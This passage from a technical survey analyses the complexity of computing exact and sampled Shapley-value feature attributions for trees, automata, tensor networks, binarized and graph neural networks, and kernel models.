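Both kinds of score sum to 2/3. The guarantor has the largest conditional score because, as before, it identifies applicant 1.

The running time grows with the number of background rows, so people usually supply a sample. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) report in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. The scores are then exact for the sample but only estimates for the population, with a mean squared error that is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows.

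Filom and colleagues avoid this trade-off for oblivious trees, the kind the CatBoost library builds, in which all nodes at the same depth apply the same test. Each leaf corresponds to a particular outcome for every test in the tree, so the leaves that $x$ and $r$ reach determine which leaf any mixture of them reaches. We can therefore replace the background rows with the leaves, each weighted by its share of the training data. The method computes the scores for every leaf in advance, using the whole training set as background, so explaining a new prediction takes only one look-up per tree.

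### Averaging over a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model can give positive probability to exponentially many inputs, so scoring against each reference input is no longer feasible. Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional scores can still be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata, decision trees, tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, and linear regression. Baseline scores can also be computed in polynomial time for these models. Since hidden Markov models can represent both naive Bayes distributions and data sets, the theorem covers the distributions that make conditional scores hard to compute.

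The proof uses automata that read several strings at once, one symbol from each per step. One string gives the coalition, with # for each unknown feature. If the instance is 111, the random reference input is 010, and the coalition is 1##, then the mixed input is 110. A small automaton $T$ can check a proposed mixed input position by position and output 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

The proof uses two operations to combine such automata. One is the product, which multiplies the outputs of two automata on the same string. The matrices of the resulting automaton are Kronecker products, formed by multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, so its number of states is the product of the two original numbers.

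Projection multiplies two automata and then sums the result over all possible values of one string. There are exponentially many strings of length $n$, but the sum factorizes. In the simplest case, with one matrix $M_\sigma$ per symbol,

$$\sum_{w_1,\dots,w_n}M_{w_1}M_{w_2}\cdots M_{w_n}=\Big(\sum_\sigma M_\sigma\Big)^n$$

With two symbols and $n=2$, this is $(M_0+M_1)^2$ multiplied out. When the automaton also reads other strings, the matrix sum can differ between positions, but each position still contributes only one factor.

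Let $W(p)$ be the Shapley weight of coalition $p$, and let $T_i$ be a version of $T$ that treats feature $i$ as known. The score is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_p W(p)\sum_z\Pr(z)\sum_u f(u)\,\big(T_i(p,z,u)-T(p,z,u)\big)$$

where $u$ is the mixed input. An automaton can compute $W(p)$ by counting the # symbols, and a hidden Markov model is itself a weighted automaton. Three projections, over $u$, then $z$, then $p$, therefore give the score. A conditional score would also require a division, which weighted automata cannot do in general.

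Trees and linear regressions translate into weighted automata of polynomial size, and sums of trees can be handled by adding their automata. But the theorem does not give a practical replacement for existing tree algorithms, because multiplying the bounds for the separate steps gives a running time that grows with the ninth power of the number of features. Marzouk and colleagues did not try to optimize these bounds.

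They also show how to compute a feature's average score over random instances in polynomial time. These averages keep the signs of the scores, so positive and negative scores can cancel. For interventional scores with independent features, every feature's average score is 0, because averaging $v(S)$ over $x$ gives the model's mean output for every $S$.

### Comparing the combinations

The table below shows how hard it is to explain a single prediction. It is based on the overview by Marzouk and colleagues, with several entries strengthened using the original proofs. "Easy models" are linear regression, decision trees, summed tree ensembles and weighted automata.

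| Value function | Distribution | Easy models | Voting tree ensembles | Sigmoid networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none needed | polynomial | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Interventional | independent features | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Interventional | data set | polynomial | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Interventional | hidden Markov model | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Conditional | independent features | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
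| Conditional | Markov chain | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Conditional | data set | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Conditional | hidden Markov model | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

The overview lists conditional scores on a data set as NP-hard for the easy models and voting ensembles, and leaves the entry for sigmoid networks blank. But the #P-hardness proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues covers all of these, because each class contains models that output a single feature. Their result for sigmoid networks with independent features also strengthens an NP-hard entry in the overview. The NP-hard entries are still correct, since every #P-hard problem is also NP-hard under the reductions used here. The polynomial entry for Markov chains again assumes positive initial and transition probabilities.

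Some entries follow from others. If a data set consists of a single row $r$, the interventional scores are the baseline scores with reference input $r$. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are at least as hard as baseline scores for any class of distributions that can represent data sets. By a similar argument, averaging baseline scores over instances is at least as hard as computing them for one instance. (Their informal restatement reverses the condition on the distributions, but the formal proposition is correct.)

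For data sets, $m$ baseline computations give the interventional scores, so the reduction also works in the other direction and the baseline and interventional rows agree.

Interventional scores are not always the easier kind. Take a sigmoid network and a data set of two rows, the instance $x$ and an input $r$ that differs from it in every feature. Once any feature is known, only $x$ matches, so the conditional value jumps from the average of $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ to $f(x)$ and stays there. Each of the $n$ features is equally likely to come first, so each has the conditional score

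$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-f(r)}{2n}$$

Computing the conditional score takes two runs of the network, one on each row. The interventional score is half the baseline score against $r$, which is coNP-hard to compute. The interventional score also depends on the network's output on exponentially many mixtures of the two rows.

### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP is the name of two algorithms with different value functions. The interventional version is the leaf-by-leaf method described above. The original, path-dependent version uses the number of training rows that passed through each node of the tree instead of background data.

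To evaluate a coalition $S$, the path-dependent version starts at the root. If a node tests a feature in $S$, the algorithm follows the branch that $x$ takes. Otherwise, it evaluates both branches and averages the results, weighting each by its branch's share of the node's training rows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by Lundberg and co-workers, presents this average as the conditional expectation and describes the resulting Shapley values as exact.

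Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six rows and two binary features. The rows (0,0) and (1,1) each occur twice, and (0,1) and (1,0) once. The tree tests $X_1$ at the root and then $X_2$. Suppose we know only that $X_2=0$. Two of the three matching rows have $X_1=0$, so the conditional value is

$$\tfrac23F(0,0)+\tfrac13F(1,0)$$

At the root, the value of $X_1$ is not given, so the algorithm gives each branch its share of the six rows as a weight. Three of the six rows have $X_1=0$, so each weight is 1/2. The algorithm does not adjust these weights for $X_2=0$.

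Here, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 happen to give the interventional value. But if we know only that $X_1=0$, the algorithm first follows that branch and then averages over the three rows in it, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which gives the conditional value. The path-dependent version therefore mixes the two value functions, and the order of the tests determines which one applies to which coalition.

Suppose the model outputs 1 for (0,0) and 0 for everything else, and we explain its output for (0,0). The data and the model treat the two features alike, so their scores ought to be equal:

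| Method | $v(X_1)$ | $v(X_2)$ | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ at the root | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ at the root | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |

The path-dependent scores favour whichever feature the tree tests first, even though both trees compute the same function.

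Filom and colleagues construct a similar pair of trees that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to choose. The path-dependent version ranks the two features differently for at least 27% of the data points. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because the scores generally don't converge to either the conditional or the interventional scores. If the features are independent, all three versions agree.

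The path-dependent algorithm computes exact Shapley values for the value function defined by its own traversal, in $O(TLD^2)$ time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The claim that it computes exact conditional scores is false. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time algorithm can correct this unless FP equals #P, because computing conditional scores on a data set is #P-hard even for decision trees.

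The interventional version is exact for the background rows it receives and takes $O(TLm)$ time for $m$ rows. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP library uses this version by default when the user supplies a reference data set. The label "TreeSHAP" alone therefore does not identify which version produced an explanation.

### Value functions based on sufficiency

All the value functions so far average the model's numerical output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that this can give misleading scores even when the computation is exact. Their example is a regression tree with two independent binary features, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2:

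| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1,1), $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, whatever $x_2$ is. But the values are $v(\emptyset)=3/4$, $v(x_1)=1$, $v(x_2)=5/4$ and $v(\text{both})=1$, so the Shapley value is 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$. Feature $x_1$ gets 0 because it raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second.

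Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The score is a correct average of changes in the expected output, but a poor guide to which feature guarantees the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. They first decide which outputs count as the same as the original prediction. For a classifier, this means the same class, and for a regression model, a difference within some tolerance. Their similarity value function is

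$$v_s(S)=\Pr\big(\text{same output}\mid Z_S=x_S\big)$$

A stricter value function, based on logical sufficiency, sets $v_a(S)=1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the same output and $v_a(S)=0$ otherwise. The resulting game is like a voting game in which a coalition wins if its features are enough to determine the prediction.

With a tolerance of 0.4, the similarity scores in the example are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the sufficiency scores are 1 and 0. (The paper uses a tolerance of 0.5, but this would count the output 3/2 as unchanged, so the example needs a slightly smaller number.)

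Another option sets $v_c(S)=1$ if changing only the features in $S$ can change the output. It is based on possible changes instead of guarantees, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that it always gives the same Shapley values as $v_a$. Under either definition, a feature scores 0 exactly when it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that guarantees the output but would not if any member were removed.

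These guarantees make the scores harder to compute. For deterministic and decomposable circuits, ordinary scores take polynomial time when features are independent. So do the similarity scores, because the similarity test for a Boolean classifier is either the classifier or its negation. But computing the sufficiency scores for the same circuits is NP-hard.

The earlier circuit algorithm adds up the averages for all coalitions of the same size without computing each one separately. Sufficiency scores are difficult to compute this way because they depend on how many of those averages are exactly 1, which can't be determined from the sum. Like ordinary scores, they take polynomial time to compute if the model is given as a complete table of inputs and outputs.

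Similarity scores are easier to compute but lack the same guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues tested them on six decision trees from earlier work on misleading scores, using the standard SHAP tool with the similarity test in place of the model. They counted the instances in which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. The unmodified tool produced between 4 and 15 such cases per tree, and the modified one produced none. This evidence is limited because the trees were small and came from a collection of known problem cases. Similarity scores can still mislead for Boolean classifiers, where they are essentially the same as the ordinary scores.

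### Explaining the model or the data

For trees and linear regression, interventional scores are much easier to compute than conditional ones when features are dependent. People disagree about whether interventional scores are the right ones to use.

Filom and colleagues describe interventional scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. The argument for interventional scores is that an explanation should describe the model that made the decision. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. On this view, it seems wrong to list a factor that the model ignores, as the conditional scores did with home ownership in the first example.

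The case against interventional scores is that they depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. Mixing two people's features can produce a combination that never occurs, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. The training data provide no evidence of what the model should output for such a combination.

Two features that are always equal show what is at stake. Suppose both are 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, and the model outputs 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0). Let its outputs for the impossible inputs (1,0) and (0,1) be $p$ and $q$. For an instance with both features equal to 1, the interventional scores are

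$$\phi_1=\frac{1+p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-p+q}{4}$$

A model that copies the first feature has $p=1$ and $q=0$, so its scores are 1/2 and 0. A model that copies the second feature has scores of 0 and 1/2. Both conditional scores are 1/4 for these two models and for any other choice of $p$ and $q$.

Supporters of interventional scores can say that the two models are different, because only one of them would change its output if someone corrupted the first feature in the database. Supporters of conditional scores can reply that the models make identical decisions about every real person, and that a developer could change $p$ and $q$ to manipulate the explanation without altering any of those decisions.

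Filom and colleagues mention that grouping dependent features and scoring each group as a single player can narrow the gap. In this example, the pair's score is 1/2 under both value functions, whatever $p$ and $q$ are. The group's score does not determine how to divide the credit between the two features, which is where the value functions differ.

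## What structure makes exact explanations feasible beyond trees?

Neural networks and voting ensembles are hard to explain exactly under all three value functions, but the hardness proofs rely on models that can be arbitrarily wide or combine their features in arbitrary ways. Computing exact scores can be feasible if some structural quantity of the model stays small.

Parameterized complexity measures running time by two numbers, the input length $n$ and a structural quantity $k$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in $g(k)\cdot n^c$ steps, where $g$ can grow very fast but the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. The larger class XP allows $n^{g(k)}$ steps, so the exponent may grow with $k$. With $n=1000$ and $k=5$, an FPT algorithm that takes $2^k n$ steps needs 32,000, while an XP algorithm that takes $n^k$ steps needs $10^{15}$. A problem is para-NP-hard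 if it stays NP-hard even when $k$ is a constant. Explaining voting forests, for example, is in XP when $k$ is the number of trees and para-NP-hard when $k$ is the size of each tree.

### Tensor trains

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* looks for tractable structure in tensors, which are arrays with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A function of $n$ binary features is a tensor with $n$ indices and $2^n$ entries, too many to write down when $n$ is large. A tensor network represents such an array as a graph of small tensors, where each edge is an index that two tensors share. An operation called contraction recovers the full array by multiplying the small tensors and summing over all the shared indices. Matrix multiplication is an example of contraction.

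In a tensor train, the graph is a chain. The function is then a product of matrices, one for each feature:

$$f(z)=a^{\mathsf T}A_1(z_1)\,A_2(z_2)\cdots A_n(z_n)\,b$$

This is a weighted automaton whose matrices may differ from one position to the next. The size of the matrices is the train's rank. Linear regression needs only rank 2, because

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&w_1z_1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&w_2z_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&w_1z_1+w_2z_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

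and further factors keep adding terms in the top right corner.

To write a Shapley score as a contraction, we collect the terms that contain the same $v(S)$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N}W_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad W_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}&\text{if } i\in S\\[2mm]-\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}&\text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

Both $W_i$ and $v$ are tensors with one binary index per feature, which records whether the feature is in $S$. The weight tensor $W_i$ is always a tensor train of low rank, because $W_i(S)$ can be computed in one pass over the features, counting the members of $S$ and checking whether $i$ is one of them.

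The value tensor is interventional. At each position, a small tensor passes the model the instance's value $x_j$ if feature $j$ is in $S$ and the random value $z_j$ if it is not. If the model and the feature distribution are both tensor trains, the chains for the weights, the model and the distribution line up position by position. We can then sum over $z_j$ and over the membership of feature $j$ separately at each position, which merges the three chains into one. The score becomes a product of $n$ matrices, each of polynomial size.

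Matrix multiplication is associative, so the matrices in this product can be grouped in any way that keeps their order. With eight matrices, four processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then two processors can multiply the four results in pairs, and one last multiplication gives the product. A thousand features take ten rounds. Each round takes logarithmic time, because the terms of each sum in a matrix product can also be added in pairs. The total time is therefore about $\log^2$ of the input size, which places the computation in $\text{NC}^2$. This class is part of NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time.

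For general tensor networks, computing the scores is #P-hard. The proof turns a CNF formula into a grid with one row per clause and one column per variable. Each row records, variable by variable, whether its clause is true yet. Merging each column into a single matrix would turn the grid into a chain, but with $m$ clauses each matrix would need up to $2^m$ states.

### What this adds for familiar models

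Polynomial-time algorithms for interventional scores already existed for trees, summed ensembles and linear models. The new theorem shows that computing these scores is in $\text{NC}^2$ for the same models and for linear recurrent networks. A tree with $L$ leaves becomes a train of rank $L$, with one state per leaf that remains active as long as the features read so far fit the path to that leaf. An ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. A linear recurrent network, which has no nonlinear activation such as ReLU, is a train with the same matrices at every step.

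The theorem also allows any feature distribution that is itself a tensor train. Such distributions include independent features, data sets, Markov chains, hidden Markov models and Born machines, which come from quantum physics.

The practical gain is uncertain. The paper contains no experiments, and by its count the number of processors needed grows with the fifth power of the number of features, reaching $10^{10}$ for 100 features. The result does show that these problems do not have to be solved one step at a time.

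### Binarized networks: width and depth

In a binarized neural network, all weights and activations are 1 or −1. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, rescales the sum and outputs the sign of the result. This amounts to outputting 1 if at least $R$ inputs agree with their weights, where $R$ is the neuron's cardinality threshold.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* proves that computing interventional scores for these networks is para-NP-hard when parameterized by depth, in XP when parameterized by width (the largest number of neurons in a layer), and FPT when parameterized by width and the largest threshold together.

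A network with a narrow first layer is easy to explain because a short summary of the input is enough to determine its output. Suppose we read the features one at a time and keep a count for each neuron in the first hidden layer, stopping each count once it reaches the neuron's threshold. With $W$ neurons and thresholds of at most $R$, there are at most $(R+1)^W$ combinations of counts. The final counts determine which of the $W$ neurons are on, and the network's output depends only on these $W$ bits. We can therefore tabulate the output by running the later layers $2^W$ times, and adding more layers makes each run longer without increasing the number of runs.

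The lender's rule (an income, and either a home or a guarantor) needs two hidden neurons. One is on if the applicant has an income, and the other is on if they have a home or a guarantor. Both thresholds are 1, so there are four combinations of counts. For an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no home, the counts go from (0,0) to (1,0), stay there, and end at (1,1), which the table maps to "approve".

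The number of combinations is the rank of the resulting tensor train:

| Neurons in the first hidden layer | All thresholds at most 5 | Thresholds up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 10,201 |
| 5 | 7,776 | about $10^{10}$ |
| 10 | about 60 million | about $10^{20}$ |

A threshold never needs to exceed the number of inputs by more than one, so fixing the width alone gives a polynomial whose degree grows with the width. If the thresholds are also bounded, the number of features no longer affects the rank. Even so, the method suits only very narrow networks. A first layer of ten neurons is tiny in deep learning, and the computation in the right-hand column is already infeasible with five.

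The same method fails for a single sigmoid neuron with arbitrary weights, because its running total can take exponentially many values. With weights of 1 and −1, the total takes at most $n+1$ values.

For constant depth, the proof encodes a 3-CNF formula much as the two-layer ReLU network did, with one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that requires all of them to be on. The hidden thresholds are all 1, but the width equals the number of clauses. (The proof assumes that a neuron can ignore some inputs, although the paper's formal definition gives every connection a weight of 1 or −1.)

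The theorem also lists data sets among the distributions for which shallow networks are hard, but its published proof has a gap here because no small data set represents the uniform distribution. The extra-feature method from the voting forests closes this gap. It adds a feature $x_{n+1}$ and a hidden neuron that copies it, and the output neuron then requires this hidden neuron to be active as well. If the data set is a single row of −1s and the instance is all 1s, the extra feature has a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

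### Compiling a network into a circuit

Another approach is to translate the network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit, then run the gate-by-gate algorithm on it. Arenas and colleagues note that researchers have compiled Bayesian classifiers, binarized networks and random forests into such circuits. In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) measured the resources needed to translate a small binarized network.

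They trained the network on the California Housing data to predict whether the median house value in a group of homes is above average. Eight numerical features became yes-or-no features (above average or not), and closeness to the ocean became five more, one per category. The network had 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron.

The first step converts the network into a CNF formula. Each neuron's threshold condition becomes a formula, which replaces the neuron's output wherever a later layer uses it. Bertossi and León avoided extra variables, such as ones for running counts, and used a satisfiability solver to simplify the formulas along the way. Extra variables would keep the formula short, but they would also appear as features in the Shapley scores, and removing them afterwards could destroy determinism. The second step turns the CNF formula into a sentential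 decision diagram, a generalization of ordered binary decision diagrams that can be read directly as a suitable circuit. This step takes time exponential only in the formula's treewidth.

| Step | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network to CNF formula | 2,391 clauses, treewidth 12 | 1.3 hours |
| CNF formula to circuit | 18,671 nodes | 0.83 seconds |
| 100 explanations from the circuit | all 13 scores each | 4.2 minutes |
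| 100 explanations from the network as a black box | the same scores | 7.7 hours |

An explanation took about 2.5 seconds with the circuit and 4.6 minutes without it, so compilation paid for itself after about 17 explanations.

However, the comparison overstates the circuit's advantage. Thirteen binary features allow only 8,192 inputs, fewer than the circuit has nodes. The experiment used the uniform distribution, so a table of the network's outputs is enough to compute the sums behind all 8,192 values of $v(S)$ together. Computing them one feature at a time requires about 53,000 additions, which should take well under a second, so the black-box time of 4.6 minutes reflects the implementation more than the difficulty of the problem. A treewidth of 12 is also the highest possible for 13 variables, so the formula had no sparse structure to exploit. The experiment shows that the whole translation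 works and preserves the scores, but not that it works for networks too large for a table.

The uniform distribution fits this data poorly. Each group of homes belongs to exactly one of the five ocean categories, but a uniform distribution gives 27/32 of the probability to combinations with none or several. Treating closeness to the ocean as one feature with five values would avoid this problem, and the circuit algorithm can handle such features.

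### Low-order interactions

Some models are easy to explain because their features interact only in small groups. To make this precise, we split the value function into contributions that belong to a set as a whole and to none of its subsets:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}m(S)$$

The numbers $m(S)$ are called Möbius interactions. The Shapley value divides each one equally among the members of its set:

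$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The lender's rule is $x_0x_1+x_0x_2-x_0x_1x_2$. With an all-zero reference input, the interactions are 1 for income and home, 1 for income and guarantor, and −1 for all three. Income scores $\frac12+\frac12-\frac13=\frac23$, and home and guarantor each score $\frac12-\frac13=\frac16$, as before.

If features interact only in groups of at most $k$, the values of coalitions with at most $k$ members determine all the scores. With 50 features and only pairwise interactions, that means evaluating 1,276 coalitions instead of about $10^{15}$. Sums of trees that each test at most $k$ features have this property, as do factorization machines, with $k=2$.

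This works only if we know from the model's construction that the larger interactions are zero, because we cannot learn how the model behaves on large coalitions by running it on small ones. The shortcut also needs a baseline or interventional value function. Under conditional values, dependence between features creates interactions that the model does not have, which is why even $f(x)=x_0$ was hard to explain under a naive Bayes distribution.

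### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks make predictions about objects such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node updates its list of numbers using its neighbours' lists. After $\ell$ layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes at most $\ell$ steps away, which form its receptive field. The network then pools the numbers from all the nodes into one prediction.

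*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) treats the nodes as players and replaces the features of missing nodes with a fixed baseline. If the pooling and the output layer are linear, the prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one receptive field. Therefore $m(S)=0$ unless $S$ fits inside a single receptive field, so GraphSHAP-IQ, the paper's method, runs the network only on coalitions that do. For $n$ nodes and receptive fields of at most $r$ nodes, this takes at most $n\cdot2^r$ runs, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $r$.

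For a chain of 30 atoms and a two-layer network, a receptive field has at most five atoms, and only 432 coalitions lie entirely within at least one receptive field. Real molecules have branches and rings. For one with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs of the network, compared with about a billion for all coalitions. Across eight chemical data sets, it reduced the number of runs by factors ranging from about a hundred for some three-layer networks to about a billion for one-layer networks on one data set. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs when the network had one or two layers. Dense graphs and deeper networks still require many runs because the receptive fields soon cover most of the graph.

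The exact interactions can also show what a network has learned. In a 21-atom molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among the ring's six carbon atoms.

For classification, the explained output is the score that enters the final softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid. Explaining the resulting probability would lose the additive structure, as it did for logistic regression, and so would using a nonlinear output layer. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a small two-layer network, accuracy was similar, but interactions appeared between atoms that share no receptive field.

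### Products of features

High-order interactions are not a problem in themselves. A product of $n$ features can have a nonzero interaction for every subset, yet its scores are easy to compute. Suppose feature $j$ contributes the factor $a_j$ when it is known and $b_j$ when it is not, and $v(S)$ is the product of all the factors. If every other feature joins with probability $t$, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

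$$\phi_i=(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\big((1-t)\,b_j+t\,a_j\big)\,dt$$

The leaves of a decision tree are products of this kind, with factors of 0 and 1. *QuadraSHAP* applies the formula to any model that is a sum of reasonably few products, with baseline or interventional values. It evaluates the integral by quadrature, as before, and reuses the products across features, so computing all $n$ scores takes about $n^2$ steps per product. In a survival analysis with 396,065 features, an explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Using fewer quadrature points, with a guaranteed integration error of at most $10^{-6}$ per score, reduced the time to 0.36 seconds. The exactness guarantee and this error bound both ignore rounding errors.

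Logistic regression fits this pattern if we explain the odds, $p/(1-p)$, because they are the exponential of the weighted sum and therefore a product. So exact scores are easy to compute for the odds as well as for the log-odds.

Kernel methods, such as support vector machines, compare an input $x$ with $m$ training examples and predict $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x^{(i)})$. Many common kernels, including the Gaussian, are products with one factor per feature. For these kernels, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, compute the Shapley values of all $n$ features in $O(n^2m)$ time. They group coalitions by size and, for each feature, compute the sum of products for each size by combining sums over the features before and after it. This method uses only additions and multiplications and ran with 1,000 features, whereas they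 found that interpolation becomes numerically unstable at around 50.

The scores use a value function in which a missing feature's factor is 1. This function needs no background data, but it corresponds to none of the three standard conventions. A Gaussian factor equals 1 only when the input has exactly the training example's value, so a missing feature counts as a perfect match with every training example. Knowing a feature can therefore only reduce the similarity, which means a training example with a positive coefficient can never give any feature a positive score. With two features whose factors are 0.5 and 0.8 and a coefficient of 1, for example, the scores are −0.45 and −0.15. QuadraSHAP computes standard baseline and interventional scores for the same models.

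*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses similar algebra for Gaussian processes, which predict a distribution instead of a single number. It computes the exact mean and variance of each score.

### Exact scores for an approximate model

When a model has no convenient structure, or we cannot see inside it, we can fit a structured surrogate and explain the surrogate instead. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) does this for predictions about graphs. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains a tensor network with the same shape as the input graph to reproduce the results. It computes the network's Shapley values by interpolation, without running the original model again. For a fixed rank, this is fast when the graph has low treewidth, as many molecules do.

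The resulting scores are exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's for every coalition, each change $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. A score is a weighted average of such changes, so it is also off by at most $2\varepsilon$.

On small molecules from a mutagenicity data set, the surrogate's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact scores. Cosine similarity compares the whole list of scores at once, so a small score can still have the wrong sign. For one set of explanations of molecules with up to 20 atoms, the surrogate took 198 seconds on average, mostly for training, and GraphSHAP-IQ took 12 seconds. The surrogate was faster on average after 50 repeated requests about the same molecule, but GraphSHAP-IQ could have stored its exact answer after the first request. A surrogate is more useful where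 GraphSHAP-IQ does not apply, for example when the output layer is nonlinear.

Heidari and Rabusseau judge a surrogate by its average error on held-out coalitions, which correlated closely with the accuracy of the scores. But the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee depends on the largest error over all coalitions, and measuring that directly would take the $2^n$ model runs the surrogate is meant to avoid.

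## What can sampling guarantee when exact computation is out of reach?

A Shapley score is an average, so we can estimate it by averaging a random sample of its terms. The model only has to run quickly, so this also works for models that are #P-hard to explain exactly. The estimate is probably close to the true score, but "close" can mean two things.

### Additive and multiplicative error

Under an additive guarantee, the estimate is within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the true score with probability at least $1-\delta$, while under a multiplicative guarantee it is within a fixed percentage of the true score. An algorithm that meets a multiplicative guarantee for any chosen percentage in polynomial time is called a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS.

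An additive error of 0.01 is only 2.5% of a score of 0.4, but for a score of 0.001 it allows any estimate from −0.009 to 0.011. We learn that the feature had little effect, but not whether it raised or lowered the output. A multiplicative guarantee of 10% would keep the estimate between 0.0009 and 0.0011. An additive guarantee matches that only if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, and we would need to know roughly how small the score is to choose that value.

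An applicant who wants the main reasons for a rejection can ignore a score of 0.001. But if 500 features have scores of 0.001 each, they add up to 0.5, half the range of a probability, and an estimate with an additive error of 0.01 can't distinguish any of them from zero.

### Averaging over random orderings

Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want the interventional score $\phi_i$ of feature $i$. We draw a random ordering of the features and a random member $z$ of the population. We run the model on an input that takes the features before $i$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. Then we switch feature $i$ to its value in $x$, run the model again and record the change in output. The expected change is $\phi_i$, by the permutation form of the Shapley value.

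Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws can stray. If each of $m$ draws lies between $a$ and $b$, their average misses its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/(b-a)^2}$. Here the changes lie between −1 and 1, so the probability is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is no larger than $\delta$ if

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

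For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, this gives $20{,}000\times\ln 40$, or about 74,000 draws, with two model runs each. The number of draws does not depend on the number of features.

To cover all $n$ features at once, we allow each a failure probability of $\delta/n$, which keeps the chance of any failure to at most $\delta$. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2n/\delta)$. For 50 features, the number of draws rises to about 152,000. Each ordering can be used for all the features, because switching them from $z$ to $x$ one at a time gives all 50 changes in 51 runs. The total of 7.8 million runs takes about eight seconds at a million runs a second. At that speed, exact enumeration would take 36 years for baseline scores and 23 billion years for the other versions.

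Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Lowering the failure probability adds far fewer draws. For a single feature, cutting it from 5% to 0.1% only doubles the number.

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives bounds of this kind for games where we know the range or variance of the changes. For example, if a feature can only raise the output, the changes lie between 0 and 1, and a quarter of the draws are enough. It also improves the bounds with stratified sampling, which divides the changes into groups and samples each group separately.

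The same procedure gives a multiplicative guarantee when the score can't be too small relative to the range of the changes. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) proves this for a game in which people share goods and a coalition's value is the highest total welfare its members can reach. A person's contribution lies between 0 and $V$, the value they place on having all the goods. They contribute the full $V$ if they come first, which happens with probability $1/n$, so their Shapley value is at least $V/n$. An estimate with additive error $\varepsilon V/n$ is therefore within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true value, and polynomially many samples achieve this. Shapley values in model explanations have no such lower bound, because a feature's changes can be rare or can cancel out.

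### Why this does not contradict the hardness results

As with logistic regression, the hardness proofs need extremely precise scores. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 50-variable formula requires knowing the sum of the scores to within $2^{-51}$, which by Hoeffding's formula takes more than $10^{31}$ draws.

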